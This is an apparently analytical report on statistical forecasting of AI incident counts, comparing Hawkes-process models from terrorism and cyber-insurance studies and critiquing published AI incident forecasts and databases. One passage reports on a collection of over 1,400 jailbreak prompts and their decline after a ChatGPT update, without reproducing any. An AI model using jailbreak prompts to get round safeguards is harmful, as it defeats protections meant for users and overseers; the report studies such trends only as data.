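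Porter and White (2012), in *Self-exciting hurdle models for terrorist activity*, did test forecasts. They used daily counts of attacks in Indonesia, including what is now Timor-Leste, from the Global Terrorism Database. From 1994 to 2000 there were 250 attacks on 158 days, with 36 on one day and none on 94% of days. Their model therefore has two parts, one for the probability that a day has any attack and one for the number of attacks on such a day, which followed a power law.

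In the first part, each attack day led on average to 0.89 further attack days. Half of those came within 16 days, but a few came much later, which raised the mean delay to about 38 days. The self-exciting model had an AIC of 1,075, compared with 1,137 for the best alternative, which had a trend and a seasonal cycle but no self-excitation. Adding a trend or a cycle to the self-exciting model did not improve its AIC.

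Porter and White then forecast each day from 2001 to 2007, updating the models as they went. They scored each model by taking the logarithm of the ratio between the probability it gave to each day's outcome and the probability a constant rate gave, then adding these up over all 2,556 days. The self-exciting model scored 27, which means it gave each day's outcome a probability about 1% higher on average than the constant rate did. The best model without self-excitation, which had a curved trend and a seasonal cycle, scored 22, so most of the gain was possible without self-excitation. Another, with a straight-line trend, scored −19 because attacks peaked around 2000 and then declined.

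The fitted values, a baseline of 0.012 a day and a branching ratio of 0.89, also imply around 40 attack days a year in the long run, but the data Porter and White used to estimate them averaged 23. This is probably because attacks became much more frequent towards the end of the training period, which included the violence around East Timor's independence vote in 1999. A model with a constant baseline can explain such a rise only by earlier attacks triggering later ones. Porter and White note that a baseline driven by outside events may explain part of the clustering.

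### Forty cities with memoryless gaps

Guo (2019), in *Common Statistical Patterns in Urban Terrorism*, concluded to the contrary that attacks were memoryless, so the time since the last attack would not help to predict the next. The study used more than 30,000 attacks between 2002 and 2014, also from the Global Terrorism Database. Guo assigned each attack to the nearest city and kept the 40 cities with enough attacks for a reliable estimate. In all 40, the gaps between attacks followed an exponential distribution, as they would in a Poisson process.

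Baghdad had the most attacks in this data, and Karkh is one of its districts, so the two studies disagree about the same city in overlapping years. Three features of the method weaken Guo's conclusion. Guo did not fit a clustered model for comparison. The database gives dates only to the day, and Baghdad had nearly 4,000 attacks in 13 years, or one every 1.2 days, so most of the clustering there would be too fine to see. And the distribution of gaps does not depend on their order, so it would look the same whether a city had a hundred short gaps in one year and a hundred long ones in the next, or the same 200 gaps mixed together.

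One of Guo's own results suggests that attack rates were not constant. If attacks had been spread over the whole period, the average gap between attacks in each city would equal the number of days divided by the number of attacks. That formula explained only 69% of the variation between cities, which suggests that attacks in some of them were concentrated in part of the period.

Clustering may also vary by place. *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) reports that civilian deaths in Syria were highly clustered, while deaths in England could be modelled with little more than a background rate.

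Adegoke (2025), in *Predicting The Unpredictable*, trained a neural network to forecast the number of attacks in each region a week ahead. Its typical error was 6.4 attacks, about 35% lower than that of a linear model that used past counts. Recent counts and their moving averages contributed most to its accuracy, but a slowly changing baseline would make them useful even without self-excitation. Adegoke did not compare the network with a self-exciting model.

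### Data breaches and software vulnerabilities

Insurers became interested in self-exciting models because a Poisson process understates how many claims can arrive together. *Predicting Cyber-Attacks using the 'Hawkes' R Package*, by Boumezoued, Hillairet and Bessy-Roland, uses 8,871 US data breaches from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse. The number of breaches in one month was a good predictor of the number in the next, especially for breaches of the same type. Under a Poisson process with a constant rate, the monthly counts would be independent.

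They fitted two linked processes to the years 2010 to 2016, one for hacking and one for theft or loss, such as stolen laptops. Their rounded parameters give a branching ratio of about 0.8 for hacking, with an average delay of 17 days, and about 0.4 for theft or loss, with an average delay of half a day. Hacks also slightly raised the rate of thefts, but not the reverse. The half-day delay is more likely to come from several reports arriving together than from one stolen laptop leading to another, because the data uses the dates on which organisations submitted their reports.

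The forecasts for 2017 were good for hacking but poor for theft or loss, because those incidents had been declining and the model's baseline was constant. The published version, *Multivariate Hawkes process for cyber insurance* (Bessy-Roland, Boumezoued and Hillairet, 2020), found that the model fitted the data better if the effect of a breach built up after a delay instead of peaking at once.

Boumezoued, Cherkaoui and Hillairet (2023), in *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation*, added published vulnerabilities as an outside cause of attacks. A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could exploit, and once it is published, many attackers can use it at once. In their model, each published vulnerability, like each attack, has a decaying effect on the attack rate. They estimated the parameters from the 2,528 attacks recorded for 2021 in Hackmageddon,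 a public list of cyberattacks that Paolo Passeri has kept since 2011. They used three different lists of vulnerabilities.

| Outside shocks in the model | Number in 2021 | Branching ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.61 |
| Vulnerabilities named in Hackmageddon's entries | 128 | 0.58 |
| Vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited | 175 | 0.56 |
| All vulnerabilities in the US national database with a severity score above 5 out of 10 | 17,829 | 0.36 |

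The fit also improved with the longest list, and two measures of error fell by about a fifth. In the fitted model, of roughly seven attacks a day, 2.4 come from the baseline, 2.0 from newly published vulnerabilities and 2.5 from earlier attacks.

If the branching ratio is 0.61, preventing one attack prevents 2.6 in total, counting those it would have led to. If it is 0.36, the total is 1.6, and prompt fixes to vulnerabilities become more valuable. The model's second phase represents such fixes by reducing both new attacks and contagion after a chosen day. Boumezoued and colleagues simulated this phase for an imaginary insurer rather than estimating it from data. In the simulation, cutting the baseline reduced the number of attacks much more than making new attacks less contagious.

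The figure of 0.36 is still uncertain. The national database added about 49 of these vulnerabilities a day, in a nearly steady stream, and each one raised the expected number of attacks by only 0.04. Part of the link may come from a pattern that both series share, such as fewer entries at weekends.

The same group checked its forecast for 2022. The parameters based on the longest list imply about 2,540 attacks, with a 90% range of very roughly 2,410 to 2,670, and Hackmageddon recorded 2,649. The model without vulnerabilities implies a range about 60% wider. But the method assumes a constant baseline, which suited 2022 because attacks rose by only 5%. A rise like the 36% from 2018 to 2019 would have put the count far outside the range.

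*Multivariate Self-Exciting Processes with Dependencies (MSPD)* (Hillairet, January 2026) presents a newer calibration. Its branching ratio is about 0.35, almost the same as before, although vulnerabilities were by then arriving at about 85 a day. Hillairet also lets larger losses trigger more claims, which would link frequency to severity.

### Burglary, fraud and repeat victims

*Self-Exciting Point Process Modeling of Crime*, by Mohler, Short and colleagues, adapts the earthquake model to residential burglaries because burglars often return to a house they have robbed or to one nearby. But a house may also be burgled repeatedly because it has a weak lock and no lights, in which case the first burglary does not make the second more likely.

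*Self-exciting point processes with spatial covariates* (2017) estimates the effects of past crimes and of local risk factors, such as bars and gang territories, in a single model. If a street's risk factors explain some of its burglaries, the model attributes fewer of them to self-excitation.

Organisations can be repeat victims too. Hashim and Woutersen (2017) analysed the time between successive data breaches at the same US organisation from 2010 to 2016 and found that it was longer at schools, universities and medical organisations. These gaps are better evidence of repeat victimisation than gaps between breaches in a national list, because they at least concern the same target.

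Attacks on one kind of target may also signal attacks on others. In *Contagion in Cybersecurity Attacks*, Baldwin, Gheyas and colleagues studied threats to ten internet services from 2003 to early 2011. They found that attacks on secure web servers and on ssh, a remote login system, predicted increases in attacks on other services. *Identification and Estimation of Nonsymmetric Determinantal Point Processes* (2026) examines which kinds of data breach occur in the same week in different sectors. This matters to insurers because spreading policies across sectors offers little protection if the sectors' breaches coincide.

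Researchers have applied these models much less to fraud, although repeat victimisation seems most likely there. Fraudsters sell one another lists of people who have already paid. A self-exciting model of fraud would need several dated reports about the same victim or fraudster, and news-based databases rarely have them.

### Clusters without contagion

A rising baseline is the simplest reason attacks can look contagious when they are not. In the self-exciting model, a branching ratio n slightly above 1 makes the rate grow exponentially at ω(n − 1) per day, where 1/ω is the average delay in days. A series that triples every year grows by about 0.3% a day. With an average delay of 15 days, a branching ratio of 1.05 produces about the same growth, even if the real cause is that three times as many people have the tools each year.

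A shared cause also produces clusters of attacks. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a vulnerability in log4j, a widely used piece of software. Hackmageddon links 30 attacks to it, more than to any other vulnerability. Those attacks would form a cluster even if the attackers had never heard of each other. The release of a new AI tool could cause a cluster in the same way.

Boumezoued and colleagues measured this error by simulating attacks from a model with a branching ratio of 0.71 and frequent outside shocks. When they fitted a standard model that left out the shocks, they estimated the ratio at 1.04, which would mean an outbreak that never ends. With the shocks included, the estimate was 0.69.

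Record-keeping also creates clusters. By November 25, 2026, Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breaches* held 106,453 notifications about 40,116 separate breaches, because one breach can lead to notices in many places. About 62% of the notifications are repeats. If repeats arrive close together, a self-exciting model fitted to the notifications would have a branching ratio of about 0.6 even if no breach had ever caused another.

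AI records have the same problem. Eight of the 27 entries for 2024 in *AI Hacking Incidents* have dates that seem to come from two disclosures by AI companies. If the first entry from each disclosure counts as a baseline event and the other six as offspring, those disclosures alone produce a branching ratio of about 0.2 for the year. An editor's search, like the one behind the Kosovo entries in the AI Incident Database, also creates a cluster if the analyst dates incidents by when they were entered.

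If events follow a Poisson process and each report arrives after its own random delay, the reports also follow a Poisson process, so the delays create no clusters, and they blur any real ones. Delays raise the estimated branching ratio when many reports come out at once, as when a company publishes a quarterly account of misuse or an editor works through a backlog. They can also put related events in the wrong order. *Timing and Scale of U.S. Data Breaches*, by Jia, Pan and Shan, analysed 19,255 breaches and found that organisations took about 79 days longer to report breaches by insiders than those by outsiders. A model fitted to report dates could therefore count outsiders' attacks as triggers of insider breaches that happened earlier.

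### Telling contagion from a shared cause

The dates of attacks alone often cannot show whether one attack makes later ones more likely. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) describes an alternative to the self-exciting model called the Cox process, a Poisson process whose rate varies at random. It also produces busy months that follow other busy months, but an attack in a Cox process has no effect on later attacks.

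Outside data help most, because an analyst can add the dates of possible shared causes to the model and see how far the branching ratio falls. Adding software vulnerabilities lowered it from 0.61 to 0.36. But the list of causes must not depend on the attacks. The two shorter lists contain only vulnerabilities that attackers went on to exploit, so a forecaster could not have compiled them in advance and would have to use the full database.

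Dating events by when they happened, rather than when they were reported or entered in a database, removes the clusters that editors and publishers create. The dates must also be precise. *A competing risks interpretation of Hawkes processes* warns that grouping events into long periods can hide self-excitation. When Boumezoued and colleagues fitted their model to the number of attacks per interval, they recovered the overall rate but not the branching ratio. They recovered both when they used the exact dates.

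Analysts can then test the model's residuals. The residual for each gap between events is the model's rate added up over the gap, which is the number of events expected in that time under the model. A rate of 0.4 a day throughout a five-day gap, for example, gives a residual of 2. If the model is right, the residuals are independent and follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance measures how far they depart from that distribution.

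Boumezoued and colleagues ran this test on their three versions with outside shocks. The version with the shortest list of vulnerabilities failed at the 5% level, with a p-value of 0.048. The second version passed with a p-value of 0.051, and the version with the full database passed with 0.17. Passing shows that the model describes the timing well, but a Cox process with a suitable rate could also pass.

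Data on who carried out each attack, and how, provide better evidence. If one group's attacks raise only its own later rate, the group has likely found a method that works. If other groups start using the same method soon after it becomes public, copying is more plausible. If attacks by unrelated groups using different methods all rise in the same week, the cause is probably a new tool, a holiday or a change in reporting.

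### What a fit to AI incidents would need

No published study appears to have fitted a self-exciting model to AI incidents, and the counts in earlier work allow only a crude estimate of the branching ratio, n. Over long windows, the variance of the counts is 1/(1 − n)² times the mean. Abraham and colleagues' variance-to-mean ratios of 1.2 for self-driving cars and 1.85 for deepfakes therefore correspond to branching ratios of about 0.09 and 0.26. Both figures assume that self-excitation caused all of the variance above the mean. If viral attention explains the excess for deepfakes, some of the contagion was among the people who reported incidents.

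A proper fit could start from *AI Hacking Incidents*, since every entry involves an attacker. An analyst would have to do the following:

1. Choose one kind of attack, such as voice-cloning fraud, because a deepfake of a politician is unlikely to prompt a network intrusion.
2. Establish when each attack happened, and treat placeholder dates as unknown. If only the week is certain, a version of the model that works in fixed time steps is available. *Estimation of Multivariate Discrete Hawkes Processes* (2023) develops one for incident monitoring.
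3. Merge entries that describe the same campaign.
4. Let the baseline grow with the number of people who use AI tools, and add the release dates of major models and the publication dates of companies' misuse reports as outside shocks.
5. Record the attacker, tool and method for each attack where investigators know them.
6. Test the residuals, then forecast later months and compare the result with a Poisson model that has the same baseline and shocks.

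The list has 289 attacks, more than Najaf had but fewer than Fallujah, and limiting it to one kind of attack would leave far fewer. The choice of baseline would be a bigger problem than sampling error. In Fallujah, the branching ratio was 0.88 with one baseline and 0.40 with another. By comparison, if an analyst knew which attack had triggered which, 289 attacks and a branching ratio of 0.35 would give a standard error of only about 0.03.

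The apparent improvement in the last step would depend on the comparison model. Recorded attacks have grown so fast that almost any model whose rate can rise would beat a constant rate, as the gain of 2,425 points in Karkh illustrates. The 25-point gain over a moving baseline in Karkh is the better guide to how much self-excitation might add.

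## Forecasts fitted directly to AI incident counts

Two groups have fitted forecasts to AI incident counts instead of borrowing a model from terrorism or cyberattacks. A team at a 2025 hackathon hosted by Apart Research, an AI safety research organisation, forecast that the AI Incident Database would list about 1,900 incidents for 2030. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) presents three scenarios for the number of incidents in the OECD's monitor. By 2030, the highest exceeds 2,500 incidents a month and the lowest falls below its 2024 level. Both groups forecast recorded incidents, so the accuracy of their forecasts depends partly on how editors and news software record incidents in 2030.

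### How the hackathon model works

The team counted incidents by year and fitted a Poisson regression, which treats each year's count as a Poisson draw around an average that changes over time. In its simplest form, the average μ for year t is

log μ = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − 2021)

The last term is zero up to 2021, so b sets the growth before that year and b + c the growth after it. The team added this bend because recorded incidents began to climb steeply around 2021. The formula gives the logarithm of the average count, so a constant slope means the average grows by the same factor every year. The fit gives recent years more weight. A later step removes any dips, so forecast totals can only stay level or rise.

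A separate logistic regression splits each total among the seven risk domains that MIT uses to classify the database's entries, giving extra weight to domains whose share has recently jumped. The team then simulated many possible futures, varying the fitted parameters and allowing more spread than a Poisson process does. The middle 90% of the simulated totals formed the prediction interval, which is meant to contain the future value with 90% probability.

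For 2025, the model also used the partial-year count, scaled up according to the share of a year's incidents that had usually occurred by the same month.

| Year | Total | Malicious actors and misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 (recorded) | 149 | 39 |
| 2024 (recorded) | 215 | 83 |
| 2025 (median forecast) | 302 | 76 |
| 2026 | 438 | 118 |
| 2027 | 628 | 186 |
| 2028 | 907 | 291 |
| 2029 | 1,318 | 453 |
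| 2030 | 1,902 | 691 |

The forecast total grows by 43% to 45% every year from 2025 onwards, close to the 44% growth in the recorded total between 2023 and 2024. Repeating that growth six times from the 2024 total of 215 gives 1,941 incidents in 2030, within 2% of the model's median. The bend, the weights and the simulations therefore produce almost the same forecast for the total as this simple calculation.

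The 90% interval for 2030 runs from about 1,250 to 2,500. Reaching that range from 302 would take average growth of 33% to 53% a year for five years. The forecast therefore gives almost no probability to a plateau by 2030, although the team acknowledged that incidents would probably level off once AI was fully adopted.

The misuse column is the most relevant to AI-enabled harm, and its first forecast looks wrong. The model forecasts a fall in misuse from 83 incidents to 76 in 2025, but a rise from 4 to 20 in the smallest domain, socioeconomic and environmental harm. One likely cause is that the team blended the fitted shares with equal shares for all seven domains, which raises small domains and lowers large ones. TechRound reported that when the news site Cybernews sorted the database's 2025 entries, deepfakes were the largest group, with 179, while the model's medians for misuse and misinformation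 together total only 140.

Smooth trends may also fit such categories poorly. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts news reports into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage, some a shrinking share, and others come and go.

### The backtest

The team ran a backtest by forecasting 2022, 2023 and 2024 in turn, each time fitting the model only to incidents from earlier years and scoring it on the forecast year. They compared the forecasts with a naive baseline that multiplies the average annual incident count of the previous three years by the recent average growth rate.

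| Year | Recorded | Model's forecast | Model's error | Baseline's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 98 | 91 | 7 | about 3 |
| 2023 | 149 | 120 | 29 | 21 |
| 2024 | 215 | 204 | 11 | 55 |
| Average | | | 15.7 | 26.4 |

The model has the smaller average error only because of 2024. The baseline was closer in the other two years. It was bound to do badly in a year of fast growth, because it adds one year's growth to a three-year average. That average is roughly the middle year's count, so the forecast is still about a year behind.

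A fairer simple rule is to assume that the previous year's growth rate will repeat. For 2024, this gives 149 × 149/98 = 227, which is off by 12, compared with 11 for the model. For 2025, the rule gives 310, close to the model's 302, even though the model was fitted to data that included part of that year.

The averages in the table are mean absolute errors. The root mean square error, which gives more weight to large misses, shows a slightly larger lead for the model because the baseline's miss in 2024 was so large. Over all three years together, it is 18 for the model and 34 for the baseline. The team instead calculated it separately for each year, which makes it identical to the absolute error.

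The backtest has two weaknesses whichever measure is used. First, it tested forecasts one year ahead, but the headline forecast looks five years ahead. A growth rate that is wrong by five percentage points shifts a one-year forecast by about 3% and a five-year forecast by about 18%. Second, it used the database as it stood in 2025, including entries that editors had added late. A forecaster working in January 2024 would have seen fewer than 149 incidents for 2023. The database has kept weekly snapshots since March 2021, so the team could repeat the test with the numbers available at the time. They proposed using the snapshots to estimate reporting delays.

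### Intervals tuned to their own test

A good 90% interval contains the outcome about nine times in ten and is no wider than it needs to be. The team adjusted a setting that controls the uncertainty in future growth. With the setting at around 0.60, the intervals missed the 2023 outcome. The team chose 0.686, which produced intervals that contained all three outcomes, and described them as well calibrated.

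The three years used to choose the setting cannot also serve as a test of it. Even a separate three-year test would be too short, because intervals that contain the outcome 90% of the time would have a 73% chance of containing all three outcomes, and intervals that contain it only 70% of the time would still have a 34% chance.

The tuned intervals were also very wide, averaging 1.68 times the yearly total. The interval score is one way to weigh width against accuracy, and lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, the score is the width plus 20 times the distance between the outcome and the nearest end of the interval if the outcome falls outside it. Plain Poisson intervals around the same forecasts would be about 38 incidents wide on average and would miss the 2023 total by 11 incidents.

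| Interval | Years covered | Average width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Poisson | 2 of 3 | 38 | 111 |
| Tuned by the team | 3 of 3 | about 230 | about 230 |

The plain intervals did better by this score despite missing a year. But they would have failed badly in 2025, because a Poisson interval around 302 ends at about 331, well below every later count for that year. An interval between the two in width would suit this series. A negative binomial with year-to-year swings of 20% would have covered all three backtest years with an average width of about 100.

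The width of the five-year forecast's interval, for 2030, is only 0.66 times its median. That is less than half the relative width of the one-year forecast's interval, although a five-year forecast should be much less certain.

### The "6 to 11 times" headline

The team summarised its forecast as a 6- to 11-fold increase in incidents by 2030. It gave the 2025 figure as 215, and dividing the ends of the interval by that number gives 5.8 and 11.6. But its table lists 215 as the total for 2024 and 302 as the median for 2025. Measured from 302, the increase is 4- to 8-fold. Measured from the 362 incidents that Stanford HAI later reported for 2025, it is 3.5- to 7-fold.

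Even the lower forecasts would require the database to have many more editors or much faster software. The median forecast for 2030 is 1,902 recorded incidents, about four times the 466 incident IDs that the database's editors added in the twelve months to July 2026 and more than the 1,618 they had assigned since it began. The team noted that one person had compiled half of the reports behind the data.

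### What happened in 2025 and 2026

Later counts for 2025 are all higher than the forecast.

| Source of the 2025 total | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Hackathon median | 302 |
| Same growth as the year before | 310 |
| Cybernews's count | 346 |
| Stanford HAI | 362 |
| Stanford HAI plus 41 late entries from May–July 2026 | 403 |

This comparison slightly overstates the model's error. The model's total for 2024 was 215, while the database's public total was 233, probably because the team kept only incidents that MIT had already classified. Scaling the forecast up by the same proportion gives 327, which is 10% below Stanford HAI's figure and 19% below the latest one.

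Most of the shortfall probably comes from late entries. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that there were more incidents in the first ten months of 2025 than in all of 2024. The team adjusts for a partial year by comparing these months with the same months of earlier years, whose records were already much more complete, so the adjusted figure will always be too low.

The 2026 forecast of 438 is harder to check, because the number of IDs added in a period differs from the number of incidents that happened in it. Atherton's roundup for August to October 2025 covers 101 new IDs, and the next roundup covers 108. The February to April 2026 batch has 109, and the May to July batch has 148. At the February to July pace, the database would add 514 IDs in a year.

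By the end of July, the database held only about 150 incidents dated 2026, plus any from January that editors had entered before February. If 438 incidents were spread evenly over the year, about 255 would have happened by then. The estimate of 150 combines 91 incidents in the May to July batch with a rough figure for the February to April batch, where 16 of the first 25 entries are from 2026 but later entries include many older scams from the Balkans.

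Neither comparison shows whether the forecast is accurate, since the new IDs include old cases and the number of dated incidents will rise for at least another year. Several late-July incidents involving AI agents, for example, were held for the next batch. If delays stay the same, the final total for 2026 will probably be near or above the forecast, but the recorded count may not reach 438 until well into 2027.

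A prediction market or forecasting tournament question about a year's incident total has to state the day on which the total will be read, because the total keeps changing after the year ends. The total for 2025 was 346, 362 and 403 at different times. A forecast of 350 would have been too high early in 2026 and too low by the summer.

### Scenarios for the OECD monitor

Cebrian and colleagues used the OECD monitor's incidents and hazards from January 2018 to October 2024. The monthly count averaged about 20 in 2018, passed 500 in late 2023 and peaked at 844 in early 2024. They extended the series to 2030 with exponential smoothing, which forecasts from an average of past values that gives more weight to recent ones.

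A common version keeps a running estimate of the level of the series and another of its trend:

new level = α × latest count + (1 − α) × (old level + old trend)

The forecast for h months ahead is the level plus h times the trend. The parameter α, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly the level reacts to new data. Other versions let the trend compound or fade further into the future, which changes a forecast for next month very little but a forecast for six years ahead a great deal.

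| Scenario | Monthly incidents by 2030 | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Over 2,500 | AI spreads unchecked |
| Average case | About 1,000 | Regulation slows growth |
| Best case | Below the 2024 level, after a decline from 2025 | Strong regulatory oversight |

A count of 500 incidents a month in October 2024 would need to grow by 2.2% a month to reach 2,500 at the end of 2030, or by 0.9% a month to reach 1,000. The two scenarios therefore differ by a little over one percentage point of monthly growth.

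Cebrian and colleagues attach a policy to each scenario in the last column, but these explanations do not come from the model. Exponential smoothing uses only past counts, so it cannot estimate how much a law would slow the growth. The scenarios show what happens if the trend compounds, weakens or reverses. They have no assigned probabilities, so the set cannot be scored as a forecast.

Cebrian and colleagues' evidence that intervention can bend such a curve comes from jailbreak prompts, messages written to get round a chatbot's safeguards. In a collection of over 1,400 prompts from December 2022 to December 2023, new ones became less common after OpenAI's June 2023 update made ChatGPT harder to jailbreak. The researchers compare the update to regulation, but a company can close a loophole in its own product for every user overnight, which no law on fraud or deepfakes could do. The drop may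 also partly reflect where the collectors looked.

The projections by type of risk are also inconsistent with the totals. Cebrian and colleagues project that incidents concerning robustness and digital security could exceed 1,000 a month by 2030. The average scenario projects that many incidents of all types combined, so this projection is consistent only with the worst-case scenario.

### The scenarios beside recent counts

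Stanford HAI's chart of the same monitor, which leaves out hazards, peaks at 435 incidents in January 2026 and averages 326 a month over the six months to January. If 63% of the 844 events recorded in one month of early 2024 were incidents, as in the totals that Mengesha and colleagues used, that month had about 530 incidents, more than the later peak. The OECD's software must since have merged or relabelled many of the older events, or the way it collects them must have changed. The monitor's current series therefore differs from the one that Cebrian and colleagues extended, though it has the same name.

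The OECD monitor's running totals show a more recent pace of about 880 incidents and hazards a month. The total was about 18,935 when the newest entry was dated November 10, 2026, and about 19,660 when the newest was dated December 5, an increase of about 725 in 25 days.

The number of events the monitor added each month over the autumn depends on which starting total is right. One reading from mid-September gave about 17,629 events, but another from the OECD, with an entry two days newer, gave about 17,048. The monitor added about 750 events a month up to December if we count from the first total, or about 990 if we count from the second. The total seems to have dropped by almost 600 between the two readings, perhaps because the software merged duplicates.

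The count, at 880 a month, is already close to the average scenario for 2030. Reaching 1,000 in four years would take growth of only 3% a year, and reaching 2,500 would take 30%. The decline in the best case has not begun. But the count is also about the same as the old series' peak of 844 nearly three years earlier, so someone who trusted that series would conclude that incidents had barely grown.

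Hazards seem to make up a larger share of recent entries. Of the 50 newest entries in the September, November and December readings, 25 were hazards, compared with 37% in the earlier totals. Counting only incidents, the current pace is closer to 440 a month, about the same as January's peak.

Changes to the monitor could cause another break in the series. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes plans to let people submit incidents directly and to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. Each new source would raise the count.

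### How forecastable are attack counts?

Terrorism researchers have had far more data than this, and their results give some idea of what to expect. Adegoke trained a neural network on attacks from 1970–2003 in the Global Terrorism Database, chose its settings using data from 2003–2010, and tested it on data from 2010–2016. The network used 30 weeks of data to forecast the coming week in one of 12 world regions.

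| Method | Typical error (root mean square), attacks per week | Average absolute error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network reading each window in both directions | 6.38 | 3.94 | 0.54 |
| Neural network with attention | 9.19 | 5.77 | 0.05 |
| Linear regression | 9.89 | 5.61 | −0.10 |
| Same week of the previous year | 9.96 | 5.62 | −0.12 |
| Moving average | 10.09 | 7.92 | −0.15 |
| SARIMA, a standard seasonal model | 11.52 | 9.96 | −0.50 |

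R² measures how much of the variation in the counts the forecasts explain. A value of zero means a method does no better than always predicting the average for the test period, and a negative value means it does worse. All four conventional methods had negative values. SARIMA, the most elaborate, did worst, which Adegoke attributes to changes in the pattern of attacks over time.

The comparison leaves out the simplest baseline, a forecast that next week will be the same as this week. That forecast is hard to improve on when attacks come in long waves, so the network's 35% advantage over linear regression may overstate what it adds. The network also underpredicted extreme surges, when a security agency would most need a warning.

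Adegoke then trained the network on shorter histories. The typical error was 7.1 attacks a week with 20 years of data, 12.2 with ten years, and 20.3 with five. The five-year version had an R² of −0.30, so it did worse than always predicting the mean.

Some of that deterioration probably comes from the test itself. The 20-year version had a larger typical error than the full version but also a higher R² (0.64 against 0.55), which would be unusual if both had forecast the same weeks. If the test weeks were instead the last part of each version's own data, the versions with shorter histories were tested only on the most violent recent years, when any forecast would miss by more attacks. The negative R² of the five-year version is better evidence that a short record is not enough, because R² accounts for how much the counts vary.

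Even in the best case, with 33 years of training data and a one-week horizon, about half of the variation remained unexplained. The hackathon model had about 16 yearly totals, most of them small, and forecast five years ahead. Yearly totals are smoother than weekly ones and so easier to forecast from one year to the next, as the backtest errors of 5% to 19% suggest. But a smooth record is little help in predicting when growth will stop. Adegoke warns that anyone applying the network after 2016 should retune it and repeat the comparison with simple methods, because the pattern of attacks may have changed. This advice applies even more to AI incidents, where the tools, the attackers and the records have all changed within two or three years.

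## Checking incident counts against better records

A forecast fitted to an incident database repeats the database's errors, and comparing it with a second database built from the same news stories will not reveal them. Checking the counts requires a record that doesn't depend on journalists. California has one for driverless cars because companies must report every collision to the state. For fraud, pollsters have asked American adults whether they had lost money because someone deceived them. Deepfakes have neither mandatory reports nor surveys to check against, so findings about them depend much more on the statistical method.

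### Driverless cars in California

Companies that test autonomous vehicles on California's public roads must report each collision within ten days and, once a year, how many miles their vehicles drove autonomously. Abraham and colleagues treated the collision reports as the closest available approximation to the truth and compared them with the driverless-car incidents in the AI Incident Database. The comparison covers January 2019 to February 2025. They describe this period as 85 months, but it is only 74.

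The database has 0 to 4 incidents a month, and the state has 0 to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series is 0.123, on a scale where 1 means they rise and fall together and 0 means no relationship. Articles may appear after a delay, so the team also tried shifting one series against the other. A two-month shift gave the highest correlation, 0.199, but with 85 months of data a correlation has to reach about 0.21 to be statistically significant.

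Small numbers explain part of this weak result. If the database recorded a random 6% of the collisions, and the state's monthly total averaged 10 with a standard deviation of 5 (roughly what its range suggests), the correlation would be only about 0.37, because a count that is usually 0 or 1 varies mostly by chance. The observed correlation of 0.123 is well below that.

The two records also cover different things. The state lists collisions involving test vehicles in California. The database's 75 driverless-car entries come from several places, and some do not concern collisions, such as allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software.

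Abraham and colleagues also sorted every month into one of six phases adapted from epidemic monitoring: no evidenced occurrence, rare occurrence, rapid expansion, endemic and unmitigated, endemic and mitigated, and rare and mitigated. They assigned the phases by fixed rules. A month without incidents counts as no evidenced occurrence, and a month with a rising three-month trend counts as rapid expansion. The other phases depend mainly on how far the count is above or below its long-run average.

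The rules gave the two series the same phase in 15.3% of months. Chance alone would produce 9.7%, given how often each phase occurs. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none:

kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

The rules made a low score almost certain. The database has no driverless-car incidents in 46 of the 85 months, so those months are assigned to a phase that never occurs in the state's series. The two series agreed in 13 of the other 39 months, compared with about eight expected by chance. A single incident can also turn a three-month trend upwards in a series made up mostly of zeros and ones.

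### Finding the dates when the level changed

A change point is a date at which the typical level of a series shifts. Abraham and colleagues looked for change points with a method called PELT, which cuts a series into segments, gives each segment its own average, and chooses the cuts that minimise

squared distances of the months from their segment's average + penalty × number of cuts

Suppose eight monthly counts are 1, 0, 1, 1, 4, 5, 4 and 4. Without a cut, the average is 2.5 and the squared distances from it add up to 26. A cut in the middle gives each half its own average and reduces the sum to 1.5. Adding a penalty of 2.43, the value used for the driverless cars, brings the total to 3.93. This is less than 26, so the method makes the cut. A further cut could reduce the sum by at most 1.5, which is less than the penalty, so the method makes no more cuts.

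The method found three changes in the database, in February 2021, October 2022 and November 2024. It found five in the state's reports, in April 2020, February 2021, December 2021, August 2023 and November 2024. Two of the five changes in the state's reports, those in February 2021 and November 2024, also appeared in the database.

The two exact matches are probably weaker evidence than they would be if the software had tested every month as a possible cut. All of these dates fall a multiple of five months after January 2019, which suggests that it tested only every fifth month, a common default that reduces computing time. That leaves 14 possible dates, and three cuts placed among them at random would match at least two of the state's five about 27% of the time. The dates are also precise only to within a few months.

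Cruise, one of the two companies with the most collisions, suspended its robotaxi operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. This is the most important change that someone forecasting from the AI Incident Database alone would have missed. In the state's reports, Cruise's collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the database, the six months after the suspension look slightly worse than the six months before it, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a burst of press coverage.

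### Correcting for delay and mileage

Reporting delays make incident counts for the latest months too low. Abraham and colleagues measured the time from each incident to its reports, discarded impossible values and delays of more than five years, and fitted a log-normal curve to the rest. They then divided each recent count by the share of reports that should have arrived by the time of their analysis.

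According to the fitted curve, half of reports on driverless cars arrive within 17 days, about 59% within 30 days and 82% within 180 days. If the database shows two incidents from a month ago, the corrected figure is 2/0.59, or about 3.4. Deepfake reports arrive much faster, with a median delay of one day since 2021 and 97.7% of incidents reported within four months. The correction for deepfakes covers only the last four months and never multiplies a count by more than five.

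That one-day median must be the time until the first article, because editors often create an entry much later. Between May and July 2026 they added 41 entries for 2025, all for events at least four months old, so a correction that stops at four months would have missed them. The corrected counts for recent months are therefore still too low, and an apparent fall at the end of the series may only mean that editors have not yet added all the entries.

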